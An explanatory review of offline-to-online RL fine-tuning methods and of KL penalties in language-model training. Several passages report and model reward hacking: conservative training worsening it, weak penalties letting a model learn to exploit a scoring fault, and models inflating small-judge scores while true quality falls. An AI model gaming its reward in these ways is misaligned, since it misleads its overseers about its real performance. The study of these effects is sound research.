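A pessimistic agent often gets worse at first when it starts learning online, which researchers call unlearning. In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) traced this to the scale of the agent's Q-values, which conservative Q-learning (CQL) can leave far below the rewards the agent actually earns. This does little harm offline, where the agent only compares Q-values with one another, but online it also compares them with real rewards.

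Suppose a robot has learned an action that earns 0.8, but pessimistic training has left the action's Q-value at 0.2. A clumsier action would earn 0.4 and has a Q-value of 0.1. Unlearning then goes as follows:

1. The robot starts with the good action, because 0.2 is higher than 0.1.
2. While exploring, it tries the clumsy action and receives 0.4.
3. Training raises the clumsy action's Q-value to about 0.4, which is now the highest.
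4. The policy moves to the clumsy action, and the robot's reward falls from 0.8 to 0.4.
5. The policy moves back only after the good action's Q-value has risen above 0.4.

If the robot had only two actions, it would correct both values almost at once, because it takes the good action most of the time. But a real robot chooses among continuous movements in many situations, and its neural network corrects the values gradually and unevenly. Meanwhile, the policy can favor whichever action's value rises first.

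Nakamoto and colleagues observed this pattern in a simulated task where a robot arm picks up an object. CQL's success rate fell when fine-tuning began, then recovered while the Q-values rose to their true range. The timing alone doesn't prove that the low values caused the fall. Correcting the values and seeing whether the fall disappears provides better evidence.

### A floor under the Q-values

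Nakamoto and colleagues made this correction by changing one line of CQL. In the part of CQL's penalty that pushes Q-values down, their method, calibrated Q-learning or Cal-QL, replaces Q(s, a) with a maximum:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\big[\max\big(Q(s,a),\,V^{\mu}(s)\big)\big]$$

Here V^μ(s) is the total reward that a reference policy μ would earn from state s. Nakamoto and colleagues use the behaviour policy as the reference and estimate its value from the rewards recorded after each state. The penalty lowers any Q-value above V^μ as usual. Below that level, the maximum equals V^μ, which training can't change, so the penalty no longer lowers the Q-value.

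If the behaviour policy earned 0.5 in the robot example, the floor would raise the good action's estimated value from 0.2 to at least 0.5. The clumsy action, with its reward of 0.4, would then look worse than the good one. But the robot could still switch from an action that earns 0.8 to one that earns 0.6.

Cal-QL had the best final score on 9 of 11 simulated tasks, which included mazes, kitchen work and handling objects with a robotic hand. Its average score rose from 44 to 90 during fine-tuning, while CQL's rose from 42 to 71. Cal-QL's advantage depended on the data. In one maze, after training on a narrow dataset in which a controller always followed the same route, CQL's performance fell and never recovered, while Cal-QL's did not fall. With varied data, the two methods performed about equally well.

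Cal-QL keeps its penalty during fine-tuning and continues to train on the old data. Nakamoto and colleagues also tried dropping the penalty when live learning began, by switching from CQL to soft actor-critic, the standard online method. The average score fell from 42 to 29. Scores reached 98 on two medium-sized mazes but fell to zero on two large ones. The evidence in 2023 therefore favoured correcting the pessimism over removing it.

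### The downward spiral

Engineers can't always keep the offline data, because it may be too large to keep training on or they may lack the right to store it. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested fine-tuning without it in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*. On a kitchen task, the success rates of CQL and implicit Q-learning dropped almost to zero and never recovered. Cal-QL recovered but struggled to improve on its starting level. Zhou and colleagues use "forgetting" only for damage so severe that the agent can hardly recover.

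They found that low Q-values also cause trouble by spreading backwards from state to state, as overestimates do. Online, the agent soon reaches situations that the old data didn't cover, where pessimistic training has made the Q-values very low. Suppose the next state is worth 0.8 but is estimated at 0.1. If this step brings no reward and the discount factor is 0.99, the training target for the current state is about 0.1. A reasonable estimate of 0.5 for the current state therefore falls towards 0.1, and the state before it learns from that lower number. If the penalty is still active, it pushes the values of untried actions down further.

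Zhou and colleagues call this a "downward spiral". By the time the Q-values recover, the policy may have lost its earlier skill. The researchers also varied the share of old data in each training batch from 25% down to zero. The less old data they used, the worse the Q-values fitted it. The Q-values still fitted the new data well, so an engineer who checked them only against recent experience would have missed the problem.

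Their remedy, Warm-start RL, begins with a 5,000-step warm-up in which the agent acts with its pretrained policy, without any training updates. The agent then trains on this and later experience using soft actor-critic, with no pessimism penalty and no requirement to stay near the pretraining data. The warm-up gives the Q-function live examples of competent behaviour to learn from, collected before the policy starts to change.

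On the tasks where all methods had to discard the old data, Warm-start RL clearly outperformed CQL, implicit Q-learning and Cal-QL. Even when Cal-QL could keep all its data, Warm-start RL usually learned faster and reached higher final performance. In the comparison that best isolates the penalty, both agents had the same pretrained networks and warm-up, and the one that continued with Cal-QL learned much more slowly than the one that switched to soft actor-critic.

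Zhou and colleagues then tried Warm-start RL on a real robot arm that had to fit a block with pegs into a frame. The pretrained policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After 18 minutes of live operation, 11 of which were warm-up, the arm succeeded in all 20.

Warm-start RL may succeed without the penalty, where Nakamoto and colleagues saw performance fall from 42 to 29, because it also updates its networks more often and trains ten Q-networks to limit overestimation. The warm-up matters as well, since without it performance was lower or much more erratic in three environments. Even with it, performance dipped at the start but recovered quickly. Whether an agent can do without the penalty therefore depends on what else the engineers change.

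### An anchor that fades

In *ANCHOR*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of the penalty and the old data separately. They first fine-tuned CQL on four tasks without any old data, once with the penalty and once without it. The agents without the penalty ended with equal or higher success rates on all four tasks, so the penalty was limiting final performance. They then kept the penalty and compared agents with and without the old data. Performance usually dropped sharply at the start without the old data, so that data was protecting early performance. The one clear exception was a door-opening task on which the agent's success rate was already low.

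Cho and colleagues tried longer warm-ups, more updates per step, different learning rates and larger networks, but none reliably prevented the early drop. They also tried penalising the Q-function for moving away from its pretrained version. This made the Q-values change more slowly, but the success rate still collapsed. Several measures of error and instability in the Q-values did not reliably predict a collapse either. Bad Q-values may still contribute, but these results suggest that the downward spiral does not fully explain the collapse.

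Their method therefore restrains the policy. During fine-tuning, the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q_t(s,a)\big]-\beta_t\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{off}}\big),\qquad \beta_t=\beta_0\,\max\Big(1-\frac{t}{T_{\mathrm{KL}}},\,0\Big)$$

where π_off is a frozen copy of the pretrained policy. The second term is a KL penalty, and its weight β falls in a straight line from β₀ to zero over T_KL steps. Reducing a weight on a schedule like this is known as annealing.

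In the ideal solution, the policy multiplies each action's old probability by exp(Q/β) and then rescales. Suppose one action's Q-value is 0.5 higher than another's. At β = 1, the update multiplies the ratio of the first action's probability to the second's by about 1.6. At β = 0.5 the factor is 2.7, and at β = 0.1 it is 148. Lowering β during training therefore limits the agent to small changes early on, when its Q-values are least reliable, and allows much larger ones later.

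ANCHOR also keeps what Cho and colleagues describe as a small CQL penalty on the Q-values. In the main experiments, its weight was 1.0 on the two kitchen tasks, down from 5.0 during offline training, and zero on the other four. The KL penalty reached zero after 40,000 to 160,000 of the 400,000 online steps, so on those four tasks the agent spent most of its online training with neither penalty.

The table shows averages over the six tasks, with five training runs per task. No method used old data, and all had a 5,000-step warm-up. The early drop is the fall from the starting success rate to the lowest rate in the first 100,000 steps.

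| Method | Penalty during fine-tuning | Success at start | Early drop | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANCHOR | KL penalty that fades, plus a weak CQL penalty on two tasks | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.96 |
| Warm-start RL | None | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| Cal-QL | CQL penalty with a floor | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| CQL | Full CQL penalty | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.62 |

CQL, which kept its full penalty, still lost almost all its initial success at the start of fine-tuning, and it had the lowest final result in the table. It finished close to ANCHOR on the two mazes (0.92 and 0.95, against 0.97 and 0.96) but far below it on the two kitchen tasks (0.44 and 0.40, against 1.00 and 0.81). Its kitchen results were also below its own starting levels of 0.70 and 0.58.

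Some of ANCHOR's lead may come from tuning. Cho and colleagues chose the best of up to 18 combinations of settings for each task, but ran the other methods largely with existing settings. However, ANCHOR still reduced the early drop on all three tasks where they tried moderate changes to the KL penalty's starting weight and duration.

The anchor may also have delayed part of the drop. On one kitchen task, ANCHOR's largest fall was 0.03 in the first 100,000 steps but 0.22 over the full 400,000. The KL penalty on that task disappeared at step 160,000. The 0.22 figure varied a lot between runs, so the timing may be a coincidence.

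Keeping the penalty constant lowered final performance in a further experiment, in which Cho and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with one that made the policy imitate recorded actions. This required keeping some old data. On a kitchen task, the final success rate was 0.57 with a constant weight of 10 and 0.99 when the weight started at 10 and fell to zero. On a task where a robotic hand turns a pen, the constant weight gave a smaller early drop (0.07 compared with 0.15) but a lower final rate (0.93 compared with 0.98).

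### Why caution costs a weak agent more

Cho and colleagues analyse the cost of the anchor in terms of regret, the total reward an agent loses during learning compared with the best policy. They divide training into T₁ steps with the anchor and T₂ steps without it, and show that

$$\text{Regret}\;\le\;T_1\,\Delta_{\text{off}}+C\sum_{t=1}^{T_1}\sqrt{\delta_t}+\text{Regret}_{\text{base}}(T_2)$$

The first term is the loss from staying near the pretrained policy, where Δ_off is the gap between that policy and the best one. The second term covers any loss from departing from the pretrained policy during the anchored phase. The limit on the KL divergence at step t is δ_t, and C is a constant that depends on the problem. The last term is the regret of the ordinary online method once the anchor is gone.

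The second term contains a square root because of Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much two policies can differ when the KL divergence between them is small. If the divergence is 0.02, the probability of any choice can differ by at most √(0.02/2) = 0.1. So the reward can't fall far below what the pretrained policy earns, provided that small changes in behaviour lead to similar situations.

Suppose the best policy has a value of 1.0. Then 100 anchored steps add at most 10 to the first term if the pretrained policy has a value of 0.9, and at most 80 if its value is only 0.2. The maximum addition over the same period of caution is therefore eight times as large for the weaker agent.

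The formula doesn't show that the anchor is worth the performance loss, because it leaves out any benefit the anchored phase brings to later learning. A companion result covers part of that benefit by showing that if the Q-values are accurate in the situations the pretrained policy visits, they remain nearly as accurate while the new policy stays close to it.

The experiments fit this account. On two tasks, the anchor reduced the early drop much more clearly when the pretrained policy was strong. On two other tasks, where the pretrained policy almost never succeeded, Cho and colleagues set both the KL penalty and the CQL penalty to zero. This worked about as well as the best alternatives on one task, and no method made progress on the other. Engineers have the strongest economic incentive to remove caution when the agent is least competent, which is awkward for safety.

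Removing caution doesn't always improve performance. In the largest maze, ANCHOR finished below its starting level, and Cal-QL, which keeps its penalty, was the only method that improved meaningfully. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that no fine-tuning method is best in every environment, and treats the choice as something to tune.

### Freezing the pretrained policy

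A penalty can also fail because the reference behavior it compares the agent to changes. Many offline methods keep an agent close to its data by training a network to imitate the recorded actions. If engineers discard the old data and continue this training, the network starts to imitate the agent's own recent actions. Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting loop in *Freeze, Don't Clone*. The agent's early experience is narrow, so the network learns a narrower range of actions, which makes the agent's next experience narrower still. The Q-function is then trained on data with too little variety for it to distinguish good situations from bad ones.

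They solve this by freezing the imitation network when live learning begins. In one of the three algorithms they tested, this network proposes several actions in each situation, and the agent takes the one the Q-function rates highest. The Q-function keeps learning, so the agent can improve by choosing better among the same proposals. Across 35 simulated tasks, freezing generally worked much better than continued imitation.

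Performance collapsed at every weight Islam and colleagues tried for the imitation penalty, from a tenth of the default to ten times the default. When they stopped the imitation mattered more. They tested different stopping points over a million steps of online training on two tasks, one with a robot arm moving cubes and one with a four-legged robot playing football.

| When imitation stopped | Final success, cubes | Final success, football |
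|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| After 200,000 steps | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| After 500,000 steps | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| After 800,000 steps | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.19 |

Freezing still leaves the agent strictly constrained, because it can choose only from actions that the frozen network proposes, and that network learned them from the old data. In another of the algorithms, a separate network chooses the actions, and a penalty keeps it close to the frozen one. When Islam and colleagues also removed that penalty, success fell to zero.

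The method also needs a network that can represent several different good actions in the same situation. When Islam and colleagues instead used a bell-shaped distribution, which centres on a single action, performance collapsed. This may explain why ANCHOR has to stop holding its agent close to the old policy, while this method can keep its network frozen. ANCHOR's policy uses a bell-shaped distribution, so staying close to the old policy leaves it little room to improve, whereas a network that proposes a wide range of actions leaves much more. Islam and colleagues still expect that a frozen network may have to adapt if the environment changes greatly.

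### When fine-tuning makes the agent worse

Most of these experiments start from standard benchmark data, but *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (Su, Luo and Zhang, 2025) used data that the agent had collected itself. In 12 simulated environments, an agent learned online from scratch, trained offline on its own experience, and then continued online with one of several fine-tuning methods. The whole process took 1.5 million steps. A score of 100 matches the performance of an agent that learned online throughout.

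Fine-tuning with implicit Q-learning lowered the average score in nearly all cases. On one kitchen task, the agent scored 146 after offline training and 56 after fine-tuning. On a pen-turning task, the score fell from 128 to 101. Cal-QL improved in half of the cases, but often from a much lower offline score. In Hopper, for example, it scored 54 after offline training, while implicit Q-learning scored 108 with the same kind of data.

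Part of the problem was that Su and colleagues allowed only 400,000 to 450,000 steps for fine-tuning, while earlier studies had often allowed a million. When they extended the Hopper runs to a million steps, performance fell sharply, recovered and then passed its starting level. An engineer with a smaller training budget would have seen the drop but stopped before the improvement.

The methods in this study all kept something from offline learning, such as a cautious way of estimating values or the old policy itself. Su and colleagues did not test Warm-start RL or a fading anchor, so their results leave open whether dropping the penalty would have helped. The results do show that good performance on benchmark data may not carry over to an engineer's own data.

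### What engineers keep, and for what purpose

Engineers most readily remove the penalty on Q-values, because live rewards now correct much of the overestimation it was meant to prevent. Some methods also remove the effects of past pessimism. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) starts a new Q-function when live learning begins, because a reused one kept giving values that were too low. Zhou and colleagues found that an old Q-function could still be useful, especially when the offline data covered many situations, as in the mazes.

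A mild guard against overestimates often remains. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, including those with Warm-start RL, each agent trained ten Q-networks and used the lower of the values from two randomly chosen networks as its training target. This makes the estimates slightly pessimistic, but it doesn't specifically keep the agent near its old data.

Engineers try hardest to protect the pretrained policy. They let it act alone during a warm-up, anchor the new policy to it for a while, or freeze the network that proposes actions. In the work described so far, they do this for performance, because the old policy already succeeds at the task. Once it no longer helps, the same reasoning supports letting the agent abandon it.

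Dodeja, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*, give a different reason. They train robots on real hardware, where random movements can damage the robot and nearby objects. Their method freezes a Q-function for the old policy and uses it to compare the old policy's action with the new policy's. The robot then takes the action with the higher value. They also penalise the new policy for departing from the old one. They acknowledge that this penalty can sometimes prevent a perfect success rate, but they keep it because it is crucial to safe, smooth movement, which the task reward doesn't measure.

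Pessimism during offline training doesn't guarantee caution during later online training. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a language model offline at three levels of conservatism, then let it learn online from learned reward models. They measured its true performance by its accuracy on mathematics problems. The more conservative the offline training, the more the model was damaged by reward hacking, which means earning a high training reward in ways the designers didn't intend. But with only three levels, this order would occur by chance one time in six.

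Nearly all the evidence for removing penalties measures success at a task. In the kitchen simulations, the agent earns reward for completed subtasks, so an arm that hit a cabinet on the way could score as well as one that didn't. The simulator resets after a failed attempt, so an early drop in success only adds training time. If the first serious mistake destroyed the robot or injured somebody, more training could not undo the harm.

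Cho and colleagues did not test ANCHOR under strict safety constraints, and they warn that five runs per task may miss rare failures. Their regret bound also assumes that a small change in the policy only slightly changes the situations the agent reaches. That assumption fails near a cliff edge, where one slightly different step can change everything that follows.

Their measurements suggest that an anchor greatly reduces novelty but still lets an agent enter a lot of unfamiliar territory. They called a state highly novel if it was more unusual than 95% of a sample of states from the offline data. On one kitchen task, 44% of the states that ANCHOR visited in its first 30,000 online steps were highly novel, even though the anchor was near its strongest then. The figure was 77% for an agent with a fading imitation penalty.

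Even a tiny risk per step adds up over training of this length. If each online step had a one in 100,000 chance of causing irreversible damage, an agent would have about a 98% chance of causing it within 400,000 steps.

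## The KL penalty in language-model training

Language models also learn in two stages. They first learn to imitate a large body of existing text, then write their own answers and learn from the rewards those answers earn. Many developers use a KL penalty in the second stage to keep the model close to its starting point. Like the anchor that Cho and colleagues used for robots, the penalty protects existing skills but limits improvement. Since early 2025, several developers have weakened or dropped it.

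### A charge for distance

The KL penalty discourages unfamiliar outputs, as a penalty on uncertain value estimates does. But it increases with the trained model's distance from a reference model, regardless of how certain the reward is.

Suppose a model starts to answer in verse, and the reward model was trained on thousands of rated poems. The reward model's scores for verse are then reliable, so an uncertainty penalty would be small, but the KL penalty would be large because the reference model rarely writes verse. If the reference model often flatters users and the reward model overrates flattery, the KL penalty would barely discourage flattery, although the reward is wrong.

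The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how developers usually calculate the penalty. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The penalty for each token is β times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability under the reference model. If training has doubled a token's probability from 0.25 to 0.5, the penalty is 0.69β. If training has halved the probability, the model gets a bonus of 0.69β. On average over the answers the model might write, the penalties outweigh the bonuses unless the model still matches the reference. The reward usually comes only once, at the end of the answer.

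### How far each weight lets the model move

For a given question x, the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y')/\beta\big)}$$

where y is an answer and r is its reward. ANCHOR's ideal policy has the same form, with Q-values in place of rewards.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula from the fact that, at the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the objective. The reward minus β times the logarithm of π/π_ref must therefore be the same for every answer, and solving for π gives the formula. Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, proves that this is the only solution when the model chooses among a finite set of answers.

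Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 while all others earn 0. At β = 1, the formula multiplies the correct answer's probability by 2.7 before rescaling, which raises it to about 3%. At β = 0.2, the factor is 148 and the probability rises to 60%. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and the probability is 99.5%.

If the reference model finds the answer only once in a million attempts, the answer's probability is about 0.02 at β = 0.1 and 0.998 at β = 0.05. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) stresses that improvement depends on what the model could already do. At β = 0.2, accuracy improves by 59 percentage points on a question that the reference model answers correctly 1% of the time, but by only 1.5 points on one that it answers correctly once in 10,000 attempts.

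The same arithmetic applies to reward hacking. If 1% of the reference model's answers exploit a fault in the scoring and get a reward of 1, while all others get 0, the share of exploiting answers also rises to 60% at β = 0.2 and 99.5% at β = 0.1.

The penalty can still help if the hack is rarer than an honest solution. Suppose the reference model solves a problem honestly 30% of the time and hacks the reward model 0.1% of the time. The reward model gives 0.8 to the honest solution, 1 to the hack and 0 to everything else.

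| Penalty weight β | Honest solution | Hack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 95% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2.4% |
| 0.05 | 85% | 15% |
| 0.02 | 1% | 99% |

As β falls to 0.1, the model mostly learns to solve the problem. If β falls much further, the model learns to cheat, while its average score from the reward model keeps rising. To find the turning point in advance, an engineer would have to know how rare the hack is and how much the reward model overrates it.

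Even a very small penalty differs from none, at least in theory. With any β above zero, the ideal trained model keeps the relative proportions of answers with equal rewards. If the reference model uses one correct method twice as often as another, so does the ideal trained model. At β = 0, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the objective no longer refers to the reference model, which makes it easier for the trained model to forget earlier skills. It can then drop one of the two methods without losing any reward.

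### How developers loosened the penalty

Much recent training uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to each question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. The standard version includes a KL penalty. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model, was trained with a penalty weight of 0.001.

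In the formula, that weight hardly restrains the model. With a reward gap of 1, exp(1/β) has 435 digits. GRPO usually rescales rewards within each group, so published weights aren't exactly comparable with those in the examples, but the ideal policy could still be very far from the original model. In practice, training ends long before the model reaches that policy, and the model can only learn from answers it produces.

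*DAPO*, a training recipe published in March 2025 by ByteDance, Tsinghua University and others, drops the penalty. According to the paper, the penalty was meant for training on human preferences, where developers want to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from its starting point. A model that learns to reason at length can move far from that point, so the restriction "is not necessary".

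*DAPO* also replaces the reward model with a verifiable reward, in which a program checks whether the final answer is right. This removes much of the original reason for the penalty, which was to stop a model from exploiting a reward model's errors.

Reasoning models do move far from the reference model during training. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open family of models, reports that a reasoning model's KL divergence from the reference grew steadily as it trained, along with its reward. But this doesn't show that all of the movement is useful.

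The *DAPO* model, trained without a KL penalty, scored 50% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, while a DeepSeek model trained from the same base scored 47% after twice as many training steps. *DAPO* breaks down the improvement from 30% with plain GRPO into five changes, but dropping the KL penalty isn't one of them. The result therefore shows that a model can do well without the penalty, but not how much the penalty would have lowered its score.

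*DAPO* keeps another restraint, clipping, which limits how far each round of updates can move the model. The limit is measured from the latest model each round, so small changes can add up. *DAPO* also loosens clipping by raising the upper limit, which gives rare tokens more room to rise. With the usual setting, a token with a probability of 0.01 could rise only to 0.012 in one round.

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a more direct test, in which the penalty pulled the model back during the second stage of training until it almost matched the reference model. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model's mathematics score then levelled off. The Skywork team set the penalty's weight to zero for all its released models.

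The same survey lists several other recipes without the penalty, including one from Xiaomi. It also lists Light-R1 and Logic-RL, which kept the penalty and still led to large reported improvements. So the penalty doesn't always prevent a model from learning to reason.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) takes a position between these. DeepSeek found that different kinds of task benefit from different penalty strengths, and that a weak penalty or none can improve performance in mathematics. It trained the model on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single stage. Rules scored the reasoning and agent tasks, and a reward model scored general tasks. A stronger penalty would make sense where a reward model gives the score, but DeepSeek doesn't publish the penalty strength it used in each domain.

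Other teams kept a penalty. NVIDIA used a very small one in *Scaling Up RL* (2025). *GUI-Libra* (2026), which trains agents to operate apps and websites, also recommends a small one. *ReviewGuard* (2026) used a much larger one to train a model that helps with peer review. By contrast, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study by Meta and Yale, used no penalty by default, even though another language model scored the answers.

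| Recipe | Date | KL weight | Task | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | March 2025 | None | Mathematics | Reasoning models can move far from the original |
| *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* | May 2025 | 0 | Reasoning | The penalty pulled the model back to the reference |
| *Scaling Up RL* | July 2025 | 0.0001 | Mathematics, code, science, puzzles, instructions | Stable training and varied answers |
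| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | December 2025 | Varies; weak or zero in mathematics | Reasoning, agents, general requests | Better performance |
| *GUI-Libra* | February 2026 | Small | Operating apps and websites | Stable training and more predictable results |
| Liu and colleagues | March 2026 | 0 | Open-ended requests | The penalty did not improve performance |
| *ReviewGuard* | June 2026 | 0.1 | Peer review | Prevents over-optimisation |

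The table shows no steady decline from year to year. Developers have loosened the penalty most clearly for mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The 2026 entries are research projects rather than reports on flagship models, so they are weak evidence of what the largest developers did that year.

### What models lose without it

NVIDIA argues for keeping the penalty because it helps a model keep improving during long training. Models often undergo entropy collapse, in which their answers become nearly identical. GRPO trains a model by comparing its different answers to the same question, so the model has little to learn from once they all look alike. NVIDIA found that making the answers more random only delayed the collapse, while a KL penalty was a stronger and more stable remedy.

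NVIDIA also suggests that others reached a different conclusion because many arguments for dropping the penalty concern models with no supervised training in reasoning. Its own 1.5-billion-parameter starting model already reasoned coherently, so it had more reasoning ability to lose. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since Skywork's test also started from a model that DeepSeek had trained to reason.

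Even NVIDIA's small penalty eventually limited the model's improvement. As the model moved away from the reference, the penalty came to dominate training and the updates shrank. NVIDIA therefore used reference resets, which replace the reference policy with a recent copy of the model being trained. It did this mainly when validation scores fell or stopped rising. After the first reset, scores rose again with no other changes to the settings. Over the whole process, the average score rose by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

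With resets, the penalty limits how far the model can move in each stage, but not in total. In the earlier example, where the correct answer starts at 1%, one stage of training at β = 1 raises it to about 3%. If the developer then resets the reference and trains to the best policy again, the probability rises to 7%. After five such stages it is 60%, the same as after a single stage at β = 0.2. In this ideal case, k stages with resets allow as much movement as one stage with a penalty k times weaker.

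Resetting the reference model matters if the penalty is meant to keep a model close to behaviour that people trust. After several resets, the reference has itself been trained on the reward. If the model began to exploit the reward before a reset, the penalty in the next stage does not discourage that behaviour.

Real training doesn't exactly follow the ideal formula. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares resets with a schedule that keeps the original reference and divides the penalty weight by 2 in the second stage, by 3 in the third, and so on. The formula predicts the same final policy for both, but in the experiment resets did better than the schedule, which clearly beat a fixed weight. The paper attributes the advantage of resets to keeping the model near a region where the reward model had proved reliable. If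 that explanation is right, a moving reference can protect against errors in the reward, provided the model was still behaving well at each reset.

The penalty can also protect skills that the training doesn't reward. Hong, Guo and colleagues (*APO*, 2025) trained a small model that works with images and text, once with the penalty and once without. On a test of visual mathematics, the model without the penalty learned faster and was ahead for most of the training, but its score later began to fall while the other model continued to improve. The model with the penalty did consistently better on general tests, and its results varied less during training.

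Hong and colleagues responded by relaxing the penalty selectively. For a correct answer to a question that the model got wrong in a share d of its attempts, they multiply the penalty weight by

$$f(d)=1-e^{\,e(d-1)}$$

The penalty keeps 74% of its strength if half the attempts failed and 24% if 90% failed. Incorrect answers still get the full penalty. Training improved the model on both reasoning and general tests, for example from 57.8 to 66.2 in visual mathematics and from 54.1 to 61.3 on a general test. Hong and colleagues also added a penalty for long incorrect answers, so not all of this gain comes from the change to the KL penalty.

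The method relaxes the KL penalty most for rare successes. This makes sense if the correctness check is reliable. But if a model finds a rare way to fool the check on a hard question, that also counts as a rare success and gets the weakest penalty.

For agents that operate apps and websites, *GUI-Libra* also found that the variety of the agent's actions dropped sharply without the penalty, and that a small penalty made scores on recorded tasks a much better guide to live performance. This helps in judging a policy without running it, because an agent that stays close to its data is easier to evaluate from that data.

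Kaddour's experiments suggest that the penalty matters most when rewards are rare. Small models had to produce a sequence of symbols and earned a reward only if the whole sequence was right. For sequences of seven symbols, GRPO's final error rate was 14.5% with the penalty and 66.6% without it. For eight, the rates were 27.6% and 92.5%. These models are tiny compared with ChatGPT, but the task resembles hard mathematics problems in that most attempts earn no reward.

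### The same weight can have different effects

A KL penalty's effect depends on its weight and on how developers estimate the KL divergence. They can't calculate the divergence exactly because a language model can write too many possible answers, so they estimate it from the answers the model produces. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found in *A Comedy of Estimators* that the choice of estimator can determine whether training works.

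They compared two estimators. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the reference divided by its current probability. Then

$$K_1=-\log\rho,\qquad K_3=\rho-1-\log\rho$$

K₁ and K₃ both give the right divergence on average, but K₃ is never negative and usually varies less. If a token's probability has risen from 0.25 to 0.5, K₁ is 0.69 and K₃ is 0.19. If it has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25, K₁ is −0.69 and K₃ is 0.31.

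Developers can then either subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss, the quantity that training minimises directly. The average penalty is the same either way, but the model changes differently. Shah and colleagues tested all four combinations by training two language models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on mathematics problems.

| Estimator | Where developers apply it | Result |
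|---|---|---|
| K₁ | Reward | Stable, best performance |
| K₁ | Loss | Unstable at several weights |
| K₃ | Reward | Partial or complete collapse |
| K₃ | Loss | Stable, lower performance |

Only the first combination pushes the model, on average, in the direction the KL penalty is meant to push it. With K₁ in the loss, the average push is zero for any weight β, so a developer could report a large β even though the penalty only adds noise.

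The popular version of GRPO uses K₃ in the loss. At β = 0.05, using K₁ in the reward instead improved one model's scores by an average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions unlike its training problems. The other model's scores improved by 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions.

This weakens some of the evidence against the penalty. Skywork tested K₃ in the loss, so part of the drop in performance it saw may come from the estimator. *DeepSeek-V3.2* identifies a related fault in K₃. When a token has become much less likely than it was under the reference, K₃ can push its probability back up disproportionately hard, which makes training noisy. DeepSeek corrected the estimator and still found that mathematics could benefit from a weak penalty or none. Shah and colleagues likewise found that smaller weights gave higher scores in both stable combinations. A better estimator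 therefore reduces the drop in performance caused by the penalty but doesn't eliminate that drop.

The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training, where the model learns from answers that older versions of it wrote. Large training runs often work this way to save time. When Shah and colleagues used answers from up to 20 updates earlier, training was unstable without a penalty but stable with either of the two good combinations at β = 0.005. They add that regularly resetting the reference model can close the performance gap between training with and without a penalty.

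### When a stronger penalty isn't enough

Huang and colleagues tested whether the penalty could stop a model from getting worse. They trained a mathematics model with *DAPO* until its score on AIME 2024 was about to fall, then resumed training from its best version, which also served as the reference for the penalty. Without a penalty, the score fell immediately, although the reward on the training problems kept rising. With weights of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the decline came later. With a weight of 1, the score stayed stable but the model stopped improving.

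The model learned habits that worked on the training problems but not on new ones. This wasn't reward hacking in the usual sense, because training and testing used the same kind of correctness check.

Huang and colleagues attribute the decline to a gap in the KL penalty, which penalizes a model for writing answers that the reference would rarely write but penalizes it little for abandoning answers that the reference often writes. Suppose the reference uses four methods equally often and the trained model uses only one. The KL divergence is then the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.4, so at β = 0.001 the model loses only 0.0014 of reward for abandoning the other three. The ideal policy would keep all four methods if they worked equally well, but such a small penalty does little to stop a real model from dropping some of them.

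Their alternative adds one correct answer from the reference model to the group of answers for each question, which exposes the trained model to methods that worked. They also change the training objective to account for this mixture. With both changes, scores kept rising where they had declined without them. A developer can replace the KL penalty with another way of keeping the trained model close to a trusted one, so a recipe with β = 0 may still restrain the model.

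### Whether it stops reward hacking

Liu and colleagues directly tested the KL penalty as a defense against reward hacking. They used a large language model as the gold-standard judge and trained smaller models to predict its scores, which ranged from 0 to 9. They then trained other models to maximize the scores from the small judges and checked the results with the large one. When the small judges gave a score without reasoning first, the models trained against them eventually received scores close to 9 from them, while their scores from the large judge fell.

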